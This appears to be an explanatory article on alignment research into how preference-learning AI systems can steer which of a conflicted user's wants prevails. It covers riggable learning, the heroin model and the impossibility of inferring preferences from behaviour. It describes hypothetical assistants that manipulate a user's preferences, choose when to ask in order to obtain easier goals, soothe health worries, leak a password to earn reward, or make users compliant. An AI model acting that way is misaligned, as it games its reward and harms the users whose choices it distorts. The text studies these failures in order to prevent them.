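# How AI Systems That Learn Preferences Can Decide Which Side of a Conflicted Person Wins

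## Inner conflict and systems that learn what people want

People often want things that they cannot have together, such as saving money and buying a new coat, or getting an early night and watching another episode. Much of the software that recommends, advises and runs errands for them estimates what they want from what they do. The estimate then determines what the software shows and offers next, so the software can affect the outcome of the conflict it is estimating. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human preferences, study when this happens, whether a system can gain by it, and what designers could do about it.

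*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health issues. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier plan or her present autonomy. It has no neutral option, because doing nothing would in effect refuse her request.

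Alice is conflicted, meaning she has preferences, at the same time or at different times, that require incompatible actions. She may have wanted both things all along, or one preference may have replaced the other. The assistant has only her two requests as evidence of which is true.

### From choices to an estimate of what someone values

A learner is an AI system that infers a person's preferences from behaviour or feedback and acts to satisfy them. A *reward* is a number that scores how good an outcome is, and the *inferred reward* is the learner's numerical estimate of how much the person values each outcome. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward over time. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the system considers. With a horizon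 of one dinner, Alice's assistant ignores next month's blood test. A *recommender* is a system that picks the posts, videos or products a user sees. Carroll and colleagues note that when designers train recommenders by reinforcement learning, the reward is generally *engagement*, which means measured use such as clicks or viewing time.

Inferring a reward from someone's choices is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The learner assumes that people choose better options more often, with some noise, and looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. In one common model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × value). When α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. Suppose Alice orders a burger on eight nights out of ten and a salad on two. With α at 1, the best fit puts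 the burger's value about 1.4 units (the natural logarithm of 4) above the salad's, and the model treats the two salad orders as noise.

That calculation does not include her request to be refused. Economists separate stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the two differ, in which a student learning a new subject keeps asking for direct answers. A model that adapts to the requests will give the answers, while one meant to help the student learn might offer hints.

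Alice's requests have several possible explanations, which call for different responses. She may have made an error, for instance by believing that the burger place now cooks healthy food, in which case the assistant should correct her. She may have given in to temptation at seven in the evening while still standing by her plan, in which case it should probably refuse. Her circumstances may have changed, because her blood tests came back clear and she no longer has a reason to diet, in which case it should order the food. Or she may have two real wants, which call for some compromise that neither request describes. *Preference Discovery*, a working paper in economics, models people who must learn their tastes by experience and who reverse their choices while they learn. Alice may likewise not know yet how she feels about lentils.

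Some tests of personal assistants assume one of these accounts. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates a user who likes emotional support in the form of stories in September but, after a series of invented life events, prefers a step-by-step plan by November. A reply in the old style counts as wrong. This is reasonable when the test's designers have specified a cause for the change. But no cause is given when Alice asks for fast food, and a rule that the newest preference is the right one would favor the craving at every relapse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) separates enduring preferences from short-term intents, such as interests that expire once a trip or a medical consultation is over. A diet that began in a doctor's office could belong to either group. The question rarely arises elsewhere because, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most metrics and modelling techniques for language models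 do not represent changing preferences at all.

More data on people's choices may not help. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), lay participants made hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney. Their preferences shifted within days, and their choices did not show why. The paper concludes that future methods must go beyond observed behaviour, for example by collecting people's reasons for their decisions.

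### Modelling the inconsistency

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer more from the choices themselves. Their first example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well without identifying what the person values. They therefore build the likely failings into the model of the chooser, so that the learner infers wants, beliefs and biases together.

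The main bias in their model is hyperbolic discounting, under which a person divides the value of an outcome at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. If *k* = 1 and delay is measured in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). On day 30, they switch and take the $100. A *naive* planner does not foresee this switch, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees it and plans around it.

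Evans and colleagues tested their learner on a small grid with donut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. A naive diner who prefers the café takes the shortest path, passes a donut shop, and goes in. A sophisticated diner with similar tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner compares many possible diners, who differ in tastes, beliefs, planning and noise, and weights each by how well it explains the observed walks. Given three trips, two that ended in donuts and one at the café, the learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the same trips lead to the conclusion that the diner prefers donuts, and the café visit has to be treated as noise.

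Human judges were about as divided. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, so an even split is possible. Background knowledge made a large difference. In one experiment, 120 subjects had already seen the diner favour the café and knew that the diner was well informed. Those who then saw the diner end up at the donut shop rated temptation as the best explanation. In another experiment, 71 subjects without that background rated false beliefs, or a plain preference for one donut shop over the other, as better explanations than temptation.

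So a learner can recover a want that a person usually doesn't act on, provided that its designers have described the right failing in advance. In describing it, they also make a value judgement. In this model, the undiscounted value counts as the diner's preference, and the pull of the nearby donut counts as bias. That seems right for the smoker who wants to quit, but someone who thought tonight's pleasure mattered more than next year's health could describe the same walks as a preference with no bias. A post on inverse reinforcement learning that Evans co-wrote starts from the general difficulty that machine learning is good at accuracy on signals it can observe but has less to offer on variables that nobody observes, such as what Alice would stand by.

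### Wanting a want not to win

People can also take sides in their own conflicts. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, defined persons by this capacity. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as eat a burger. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt uses *will* for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to move him to take it.

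Frankfurt compares three addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. A system that learned only from their drug-taking would infer the same reward for all three.

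Alice's first request looks a lot like a second-order volition. She expects to want fast food and asks, in advance, for that want not to move her. This makes the request a different kind of evidence from a dinner order and a reason to give it extra weight, though how much is harder to say. Frankfurt allows that second-order desires can conflict. Alice may want to be disciplined and also want to be someone who does not fuss about food. Lecture notes from Pomona College raise the possibility that a person might sometimes be freer acting on the first-order desire. This might be true of someone whose upbringing left them ashamed of a harmless appetite. Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's later articles put more emphasis on which of these elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Engagement data are unlikely to settle that. Preferences about which preferences to have, or about how they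 may change, are also called meta-preferences, and some designers propose to ask users for them directly.

### Finding out and changing

Suppose Alice's assistant starts with even odds on whether Alice, after thinking it over, would stand by the diet or the burgers. Six months later its estimate is twenty to one for the burgers. It might have asked her on a calm morning and learned that she had started the diet to please her sister and had resented it from the first week. Or it might have reassured her every time she worried about her health, until she stopped worrying. The estimate is accurate in both cases, but in the second the assistant made it true. Theorists call a learning process *riggable* if its expected conclusion depends in this way on how the learner acts.

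Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story along the second line. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her health concerns yields more of it than continually encouraging good habits. The best policy by that measure ignores her original wish and supports routine unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what happened, although the Alice who made the first request might have found it horrifying. This thought experiment shows how an objective can favour such a policy, but not how often real assistants learn one.

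Her endorsement at the end does not settle the matter either. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he holds both of them fully responsible for the drug-taking. His account concerns how a person's desires fit together when they act, so desires that somebody else engineered to fit can satisfy it. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters how the desires came to fit. It matters a great deal for a system that learns preferences, because if the system can produce the endorsement, it can also produce the evidence that the system was right.

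Serving one preference over another is different from changing the preferences. A *preference shift* is a change in what Alice wants, and she can eat burgers every night without one. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* when every policy that is best by that objective makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would with a system that does nothing. An assistant can change Alice's preferences by accident, without this incentive, and a poorly trained assistant can have the incentive but never find a policy that exploits it.

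### Four routes to the same dinner

**Serving it more often.** The assistant resolves each clash between the burger and the diet in favour of the burger. This can leave Alice's wants exactly as they were and change only what she eats. But it may also limit what she learns about her own tastes. In the *Preference Discovery* model, people never learn their taste for some goods, because trying something new means giving up something else. If the assistant always orders burgers, Alice can't find out whether she would have liked the alternative.

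**Triggering it more often.** Many wants depend on cues, so the assistant can trigger one by showing Alice a picture of fries at six o'clock. Similarly, in the grid world of Evans and colleagues, a diner with fixed tastes ends up at the café or the donut shop depending on whether the path runs past the donuts. A sophisticated diner can avoid the donuts by taking another route, but someone whose phone picks the route may not get the chance. Cues can change Alice's choices without changing her underlying preferences, but a learner that counts choices as evidence will still raise its estimate of how much she values burgers.

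When a system repeatedly serves one of a person's conflicting wants, that want may grow stronger, which is a preference shift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more short, fast, stimulating content. Over time, this may shorten users' attention spans and reduce their engagement with longer material. The paper accepts that preference change is natural, but its concern is large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave the person worse off.

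**Arguing for the burger.** The assistant gives Alice reasons or reassurance, as in the story of the soothed worries. It could tell her truthfully that her latest results make an occasional burger harmless, or tell her falsely that doctors exaggerate. Either claim could change her mind just as much. Because arguments work by changing her beliefs, an outsider can at least check whether the claims were true, which isn't possible with a picture of fries.

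The routes can combine, and an order history is not enough to tell them apart. Taking the assistant away for a month might make the difference clearer. If it had only served or triggered the craving, Alice's old pattern would probably return fairly quickly. A habit would presumably fade more slowly, and a change of mind might not fade at all.

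## Theory: a learner that can steer what it learns

Alice's orders may not show how her assistant came to favor burgers, but its learning rule can show whether it stood to gain from steering her. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of such rules. Designers often have a system learn a reward first and pursue it later, so nothing it does in the second stage can change what it learned in the first. The paper considers a learner that does both at once, over a single run. If Alice's answers determine what counts as success, an assistant that learns this way can raise its score by getting different answers from her.

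### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

In the model, the learner takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The complete sequence is a *history*, *h*. A *reward function*, *R*, assigns a number to every complete history. A *reward-learning process* is a rule that assigns a probability, P(R | h), to each reward function once the history is complete. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, points out that this definition is broad enough to cover even a system that writes down its own goal.

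The learner looks for the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h), summed over every history and every reward function.

V is the average score of the histories that the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. Each history is scored by the reward function the learner holds at the end of it. An action can therefore raise V either by leading to better results or by changing the reward function that scores them.

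The paper's running example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward is worth 10 and the doctor reward is worth 1. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child asks the mother because her answer leads to the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer, and has in effect chosen a career by choosing which parent to ask.

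This process is riggable. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function,

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over every history and every reward function,

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point partway through the run. A stronger condition concerns where the goal comes from. Call a full description of how the world would respond to the learner an *environment*, μ. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone fixes the odds on each reward function, so that

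P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over every environment.

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The child's rule, "ask a parent and take the answer as final", can fit any of these categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents. If they are certain to agree, the rule is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, it is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, but the child can still influence it. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking her makes banker certain and asking him makes doctor certain, so no fact about that world can fix the right goal regardless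 of whom the child asks.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that an uninfluenceable process resembles a medical treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one resembles a treatment with no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but a doctor who knows which patients it helps can still have a large effect by choosing who gets it.

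### Paying for the easier goal

Armstrong and colleagues then make asking the mother cost 1 under both goals. The rewards are now as follows.

| Action | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Goal the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father is better by both the banker reward and the doctor reward. But the child scores each action by the goal it leads to, so it compares 9 with 1 and still asks the mother. The paper calls this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that another policy would have done better by every reward function the learner might adopt.

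A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post about the same problem, asked whether the learner could choose each action by its current estimate and update only afterwards. At even odds, asking the mother would score 4.5 and asking the father 5.5, so this learner would ask the father and avoid the charge. The reply was that the current estimate also depends on what the learner did earlier. In addition, a learner that judged a whole multi-step plan by its current estimate would have no reason to ask anyone anything, since an answer could not raise the plan's score.

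### Asking Alice at seven in the evening

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a person with conflicting wants, but their example applies to Alice with few changes. Her assistant can ask what she wants at seven in the evening, when she is hungry and will say burgers. Or it can ask on Sunday morning, when she is planning her week and will say the diet. It takes the first answer as final. Suppose that satisfying the burger goal earns the assistant a reward of 10 and satisfying the diet goal earns it 1. The assistant asks at seven. It still does so if asking then annoys her and lowers the reward by 1 under either goal.

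In this version, Alice's wants need not change, because she already had both and the assistant chose which one to hear. But the same formula would also reward the assistant for talking her out of the diet before Sunday, since only the final answer enters the score. A riggable process thus gives the assistant an incentive to get the easier answer, and the simplest way to get it may or may not involve changing her preferences.

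The assistant can gain by choosing when to ask Alice only because she is conflicted and would answer differently at the two times.

Some designers would object that a competent learner does not take answers at face value. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, another early post, expected people optimistic about value learning to find it obvious that the conclusion should depend only on how the world was at the start. Such a learner treats what Alice would stand by as a hidden fact and her answers as clues to it. Suppose it starts with even odds between burgers and diet. In its model, she says "burgers" at seven with probability 0.9 if she would stand by the burgers, and 0.8 if she would stand by the diet. If she says "burgers", its estimate for burgers rises only to 53%. If she says "diet", which is less likely, the estimate falls to 33%. The average, weighted by how often each answer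 occurs, is exactly 50%, so the assistant can't expect asking at seven to move its estimate toward burgers.

This protection depends on the learner's model of Alice being accurate. Suppose her real behaviour is as just described, but the learner believes that she would say "burgers" at seven only 20% of the time if she stood by the diet. Then "burgers" moves its estimate to 82%, "diet" moves it to 11%, and its average estimate after asking is 71%. The learner's model predicts no drift, but a system trained by trial and error on real conversations would still collect more reward by asking at seven. The argument also assumes there is a fact about what Alice would stand by, and there may not be one if she has not made up her mind.

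More careful questioning can be riggable too. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI system that must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. Under one rule, the system works out which guard is truthful and then obeys that guard's answer. If it expects the answer "cake" but could satisfy "death" more easily, it gains by stopping just short of certainty about the guards, so that it never has to accept the answer. Similarly, an assistant told to ask Alice only once it was sure she was calm could put off becoming sure. By contrast, asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process according to the post, even though the guard may be the liar and the system may then learn the wrong thing.

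A small increase in what a system can do may be enough to make its learning riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading means obtaining reward without doing the intended task) describes a bot that guards a private forum and earns reward by admitting users who know the password. While the bot can only ask for the password, it can't affect who knows it. Once it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in. Conversational assistants can also send any message, and one that gives Alice reasons to have a burger may later count those reasons as hers.

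### A fair coin and a thrown game

A learner can still manipulate what it learns when the average is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess in which a coin toss decides which side the learner plays. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise, and if it plays black, it gets the opposite reward. Before the toss, the learner can swap the two rewards without swapping the pieces.

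With or without the swap, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, a learner playing white earns its reward when white does not win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose. The learner cannot make either goal more likely overall, but it can arrange to have each goal when that goal is easy to achieve.

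An assistant could pass the same test without consulting Alice. If she is equally likely to answer burgers or the diet, the assistant can toss a fair coin instead of asking her, and the average stays the same. It would have its goal sooner, but that goal would not depend on her answer.

This kind of balance is also fragile, according to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. In the career example, it requires the learner to think "mother says banker, father says doctor" exactly as likely as the reverse. If the learner finds one parent's diary, the two probabilities will probably stop being equal, and the process becomes riggable. But if both answers have a common cause, such as an agreement between the parents, the diary changes the learner's estimate by the same amount whichever parent it asks. For Alice, the balance would require that she is as likely to want burgers when hungry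 and salad when planning as the other way round, which few people who have shopped for food while hungry would believe.

The paper proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same average goals, and so the same best policies. In the career example with four equally likely combinations, however, the matching process sets a goal that neither parent recommended in the world where both would say banker. That goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

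### What the theorem covers

The child who gives up reward to ask the mother is an example of a more general problem. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner that maximises V never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions would make its best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the rule that connects histories to goals but changes the reward each goal assigns, in a way that preserves weighted averages.

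The proof builds a small copy of the career example. If a process is riggable, there is a last point at which two actions lead to different average goals. The proof assigns payoffs so that the first action earns 1 under the goal it leads to and −1 under the goal the second action leads to. The second action earns one more under each goal, 2 and 0 respectively. But the learner judges each action by the goal that action leads to, so it compares 1 with 0 and takes the first action.

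The theorem guarantees that every riggable learning process wastes reward under some payoffs, but not under all of them. In the original career example, where asking the mother carries no penalty, the process is just as riggable, yet the child loses nothing by either standard. How often wasteful payoffs occur in practice, and how much reward is lost, depend on the rewards in the particular case. For Alice, they depend on what makes her desire for burgers easier to satisfy than her desire to diet.

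### Experiments on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained learners on a four-by-three grid. The money is one step north of the starting square, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money scores 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor reward, and every step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the learner reaches determines its goal. If it reaches neither, its goal is an even mixture of the two rewards.

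The learners used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Q-learning was run 1,000 times for each set-up. Each standard learner had a counterpart whose correct goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not the learner asked her. The mother's answer also defined the true reward for both learners.

| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | Counterpart's reward |
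|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, banker or doctor equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterpart goes straight to the money, while the standard learner first walks to the mother and back for an answer that was never in doubt. The standard learner's rule gives full weight to the banker reward only after she has answered, so under that rule the trip is worth the four extra steps.

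The second case is more troubling because the parents agree. Either would say doctor, which would leave the learner with a goal that earns very little reward. If it asks neither, it keeps a half-weight on banking, so by its own estimate taking the money earns half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. Its true reward is −0.1, because it should have taken the stethoscope. An assistant with the same incentive would never ask Alice about the diet if it expected her to confirm it.

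In the third case, the learner asks the father because he is closer, and when the parents disagree it ends up with the wrong career. How bad this looks depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father's word were the standard, the learner that asked him would actually earn 5.2, and the one that followed the mother would earn 2.25. The experiment can show that the standard learner chooses whom to listen to by convenience, but not which parent it should listen to.

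These experiments are illustrations in which the designers chose the payoffs and the learner can be in only 36 states. They confirm that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds the policies the theory predicts, although slowly in the third case. Nobody programmed the learners to avoid questions. The experiments don't estimate how often larger systems learn such policies.

### Goals from a world without the learner

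The counterpart in these experiments uses a remedy that works for any reward-learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If a system must maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can discover its goal but not change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the note itself. If the goal is what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, the system can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what would have been there.

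Formally, the designers choose a default policy, π₀, and define the goal by what the original process would have concluded under it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h), summed over every history.

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on the learner's actual behaviour, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the grid experiments, the default policy was to walk three steps east, which leads to the mother.

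For Alice, the goal might be what she would have said on Sunday morning if she had never used the assistant. Talking her out of the diet would then leave the assistant's goal unchanged. However, the assistant would have to estimate an answer she never gives, so its mistakes would be hard to detect. The goal could also be what she would have said at seven, which is just as uninfluenceable but favors the burgers instead of the diet. The remedy therefore moves the decision from the learner to the designers, who may have no better claim to make it for her.

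It also leaves open a different way to gain by influencing her. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a critic imagined a system whose fixed goal is the amount that its human teacher smiles. Nothing the system does can change this goal, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it can still gain by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The critic concluded that the definition needs further constraints, perhaps ones that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. Similarly, an assistant with the fixed goal of keeping Alice satisfied can still gain by soothing her worries.

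Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. They write that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs. A correction is an event in the history, and the learner's behaviour affects whether it happens. Suppose Alice's doctor clears her to eat what she likes, and she tells the assistant to change its goal. If such instructions take effect, an assistant that prefers the burger goal can gain by prompting them, and one that prefers the diet goal can gain by discouraging them. Designers can avoid this with an uninfluenceable process only if they settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" Alice and what counts as her answer.

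Other proposals would make it easier to correct a system's goal if it turns out to be bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends updating the reward continuously as a system interacts with its designer and its surroundings, because people cannot be expected to specify a good one at the outset. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan for a neural network that would compute the reward from the system's interactions with its user. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. But such designs also give the system a way to influence the source of its goal.

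*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes techniques that might ease this conflict. One aim is to let a reward depend on an event without giving the system a motive to make that event more or less likely. If that worked for Alice's corrections, she could change the assistant's goal, and the assistant would gain nothing by encouraging or preventing her. Armstrong and colleagues later left it to further research whether a learning process could be "almost unriggable" and also easier for people to modify while it runs.

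## Theory: what makes one preference easier to satisfy than another

Alice's assistant chose to ask her at seven in the evening because the burger goal was worth 10 to it and the diet goal was worth 1. Those numbers were assumptions. To call one of her wants easier to satisfy, the assistant must compare scores from two different preferences, and her behaviour may not determine how those scores compare.

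Someone who values a burger at 10 and a salad at 2 makes the same choices as someone who values them at −10 and −18. Adding a constant to every score in a reward function never changes the ranking of outcomes, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. An observer who sees only choices therefore can't tell these two people apart.

Subtracting a constant from every score under one goal can change the assistant's choice only if the assistant can influence which goal it learns. Suppose the odds between Alice's two goals stay even whatever the assistant does. Subtracting 20 from every burger score then lowers every action's average score by 10, so the best action stays the same. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about acting under uncertainty between moral theories, that such shifts are harmless when an agent adds preferences together. But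 suppose the assistant can choose the goal by choosing when to ask. The same subtraction now lowers only the score of asking at seven, from 10 to −10. Asking on Sunday still scores 1, so the assistant waits for Sunday, even though Alice would make the same choices as before.

### The heroin model

Armstrong's *Heroin model* describes an uninfluenceable learner, which treats a person's preferences as a historical fact it cannot affect. This kind of learning is meant to be safe. The learner can force heroin on the person or not, and the person then reacts in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The reactions have almost no value in themselves, but the learner uses them as evidence of what the person wants.

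The learner considers five simple preferences, from strong liking to strong dislike. It also considers twenty conditional ones, such as strongly wanting heroin if it has been forced on you and mildly wanting to avoid it if it hasn't. Satisfying a strong preference scores 2 points and satisfying a mild one scores 1, while frustrating them scores -2 and -1. The learner assumes that people act rationally on whatever preference they have.

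The learner starts with a 45% probability that people react to heroin with strong dislike, 45% that they react with mild dislike, and 10% for all other reactions. Even if all of that 10% went to strong liking, forcing heroin on the person would score 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and leaving the person alone would score 1.15, so the learner leaves the person alone.

Then the learner learns everything about how people behave. A person forced to take heroin desperately seeks more, and a person left alone moderately avoids it. If people are rational, only one of the 25 preferences fits both reactions, the conditional one above. Under that preference, forcing heroin on someone scores 2, because they will strongly want it and have it. Leaving them alone satisfies only a mild wish and scores 1, so the learner forces the heroin.

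Armstrong traces the mistake to the assumption of rationality. On a better model, forced heroin causes strong seeking whatever the person wanted before, so the seeking is not evidence of a preference. The learner would then have only the mild avoidance as evidence. With the same starting odds, mild dislike would have a probability of at least 82%, and the learner would leave the person alone. The learner that assumes rationality made a worse decision even as its predictions improved, and it cannot discover its mistake by watching people, because any behaviour is compatible with rationality if the preference is complicated enough.

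An assistant could reason the same way about Alice. It might notice that she orders burgers eagerly in weeks when it shows her pictures of fries, and slightly prefers cooking in other weeks. If it treated both patterns as rational, it could conclude that she is better off in the weeks with the pictures.

Some commenters doubted that the person in the model was irrational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. It would be sensible to refuse the drug before the first dose and seek it afterwards. The learner would be right about the conditional preference, but forcing the first dose would only harm the person. Another commenter replaced the heroin with a single sock, which prompts the person to look for a second one. Giving someone the sock seems acceptable, although the pattern of behaviour is the same.

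### Taking 1,000 points off one branch

In the discussion of *Heroin model*, one commenter argued that the learner's observations do not determine what it should do. The person never gets to choose whether the learner forces heroin on them, so their choices don't show whether they prefer life with forced heroin or without it. A preference that scores life with forced heroin 1,000 points lower predicts the same reactions.

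| Preference the learner infers | Predicted reactions | Score for forcing heroin | Score for not forcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dislike in all cases | Mild avoidance in both cases | −1 | 1 |
| Strong liking if forced, mild dislike if not | Strong seeking if forced, mild avoidance if not | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with 1,000 taken off the forced branch | Strong seeking if forced, mild avoidance if not | −998 | 1 |

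The last two rows fit the evidence equally well but lead to opposite actions. Subtracting 1.5 would be enough to reverse the decision. A large subtraction seems right for the withdrawal drug, because each later dose only relieves misery that the first one caused.

Armstrong's scoring rule turns the strength of a reaction directly into points, so his learner's calculation never includes the possibility in the last row. He replied to the commenter that he had first set up the model with reward signals, and that the learner would estimate their size from the person's later behaviour. In that version, desperately seeking heroin indicates a high reward. The commenter asked why it couldn't equally indicate that going without heroin had become very bad, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point.

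He also replied that any comparison between utility functions needs a *normalisation*, a rule that puts them on a common scale, and he wondered whether such a rule could also cover the branches of a conditional preference. The commenter proposed looking at what the person does about the trigger. Suppose an event X always accompanies the heroin and the person can affect X. A rational person will try to cause X if they are better off in the heroin branch and prevent it if they are worse off. If the person does neither, the learner should score the branches about equally, which leaves it no incentive to cause X.

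For Alice, the test might be whether she mutes notifications from the burger place. This is better evidence than her orders, because it shows whether she prefers evenings with a craving or without one. But it works only if she foresees the craving. Like the naive diner who walks past the donut shop, she may leave the notifications on because she doesn't expect them to tempt her, and the learner would wrongly infer that she doesn't mind the craving.

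The two also disagreed about whether to call this making preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter took that phrase to mean giving people wants that are already fulfilled, such as wanting the speed of light to exceed 100 metres per second. Heroin could make preferences harder to satisfy, since addicts might demand twice as much as the learner could supply, and a learner that scored how strongly they sought the drug might still give it to them. Armstrong answered that replacing someone's wishes about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin does seem to make their preferences easier to satisfy. He thought the learner would eventually offer an addict heroin in exchange for confirming whatever reward function it named.

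The heroin learner and the assistant that misjudged Alice's answers at seven both gain by steering because their models of the person are wrong, so neither case shows that learners in general will push people toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. As the objection shows, which way a learner pushes depends on how it scores one branch against the other, and that scoring comes from its prior or from a normalisation its designers chose.

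### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong tried to use this dependence in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He considers a system that earns reward by maximising any goal the person agrees to. The system picks the goal that yields the most reward, so shifting or rescaling the goals can change its choice. If burgers score 10 and the diet scores 1, the assistant would turn Alice into a burger enthusiast, but if its designers multiplied the diet scores by 20, it would turn her into a diet fanatic.

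If the system could not affect Alice's preferences, rescaling the goals would not change them. So designers might test for manipulation by rescaling the goals and checking whether her final preferences change. Armstrong found that this test fails if the system can turn her into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. Systems with many different scorings would all do this, so her final preferences would look the same each time.

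The yes-man example also weakens the 1,000-point objection. The scale determines which of Alice's wants the assistant would strengthen, but making her agreeable could raise the assistant's score on almost any scale, because it could then propose whichever goal scored best. Armstrong gives no formal model of this, and the incentive would depend on how hard it is to make someone so compliant.

### Every reward fits the behaviour

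Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They suppose that the learner has complete data on what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help. The learner still has to work out which part of the behaviour comes from wants and which from biases.

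Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Several accounts of Alice therefore predict her dinners perfectly. She might be perfectly rational and get 1 point for everything she does and 0 for anything else. She might want nothing and act as she does anyway. Or she might hate everything she does and reliably pick the worst option.

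When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three absurd accounts of Alice are among the simplest that fit. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of similar length that reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek low scores instead of high ones, so the learner cannot use simplicity to determine whether Alice likes burgers or hates them.

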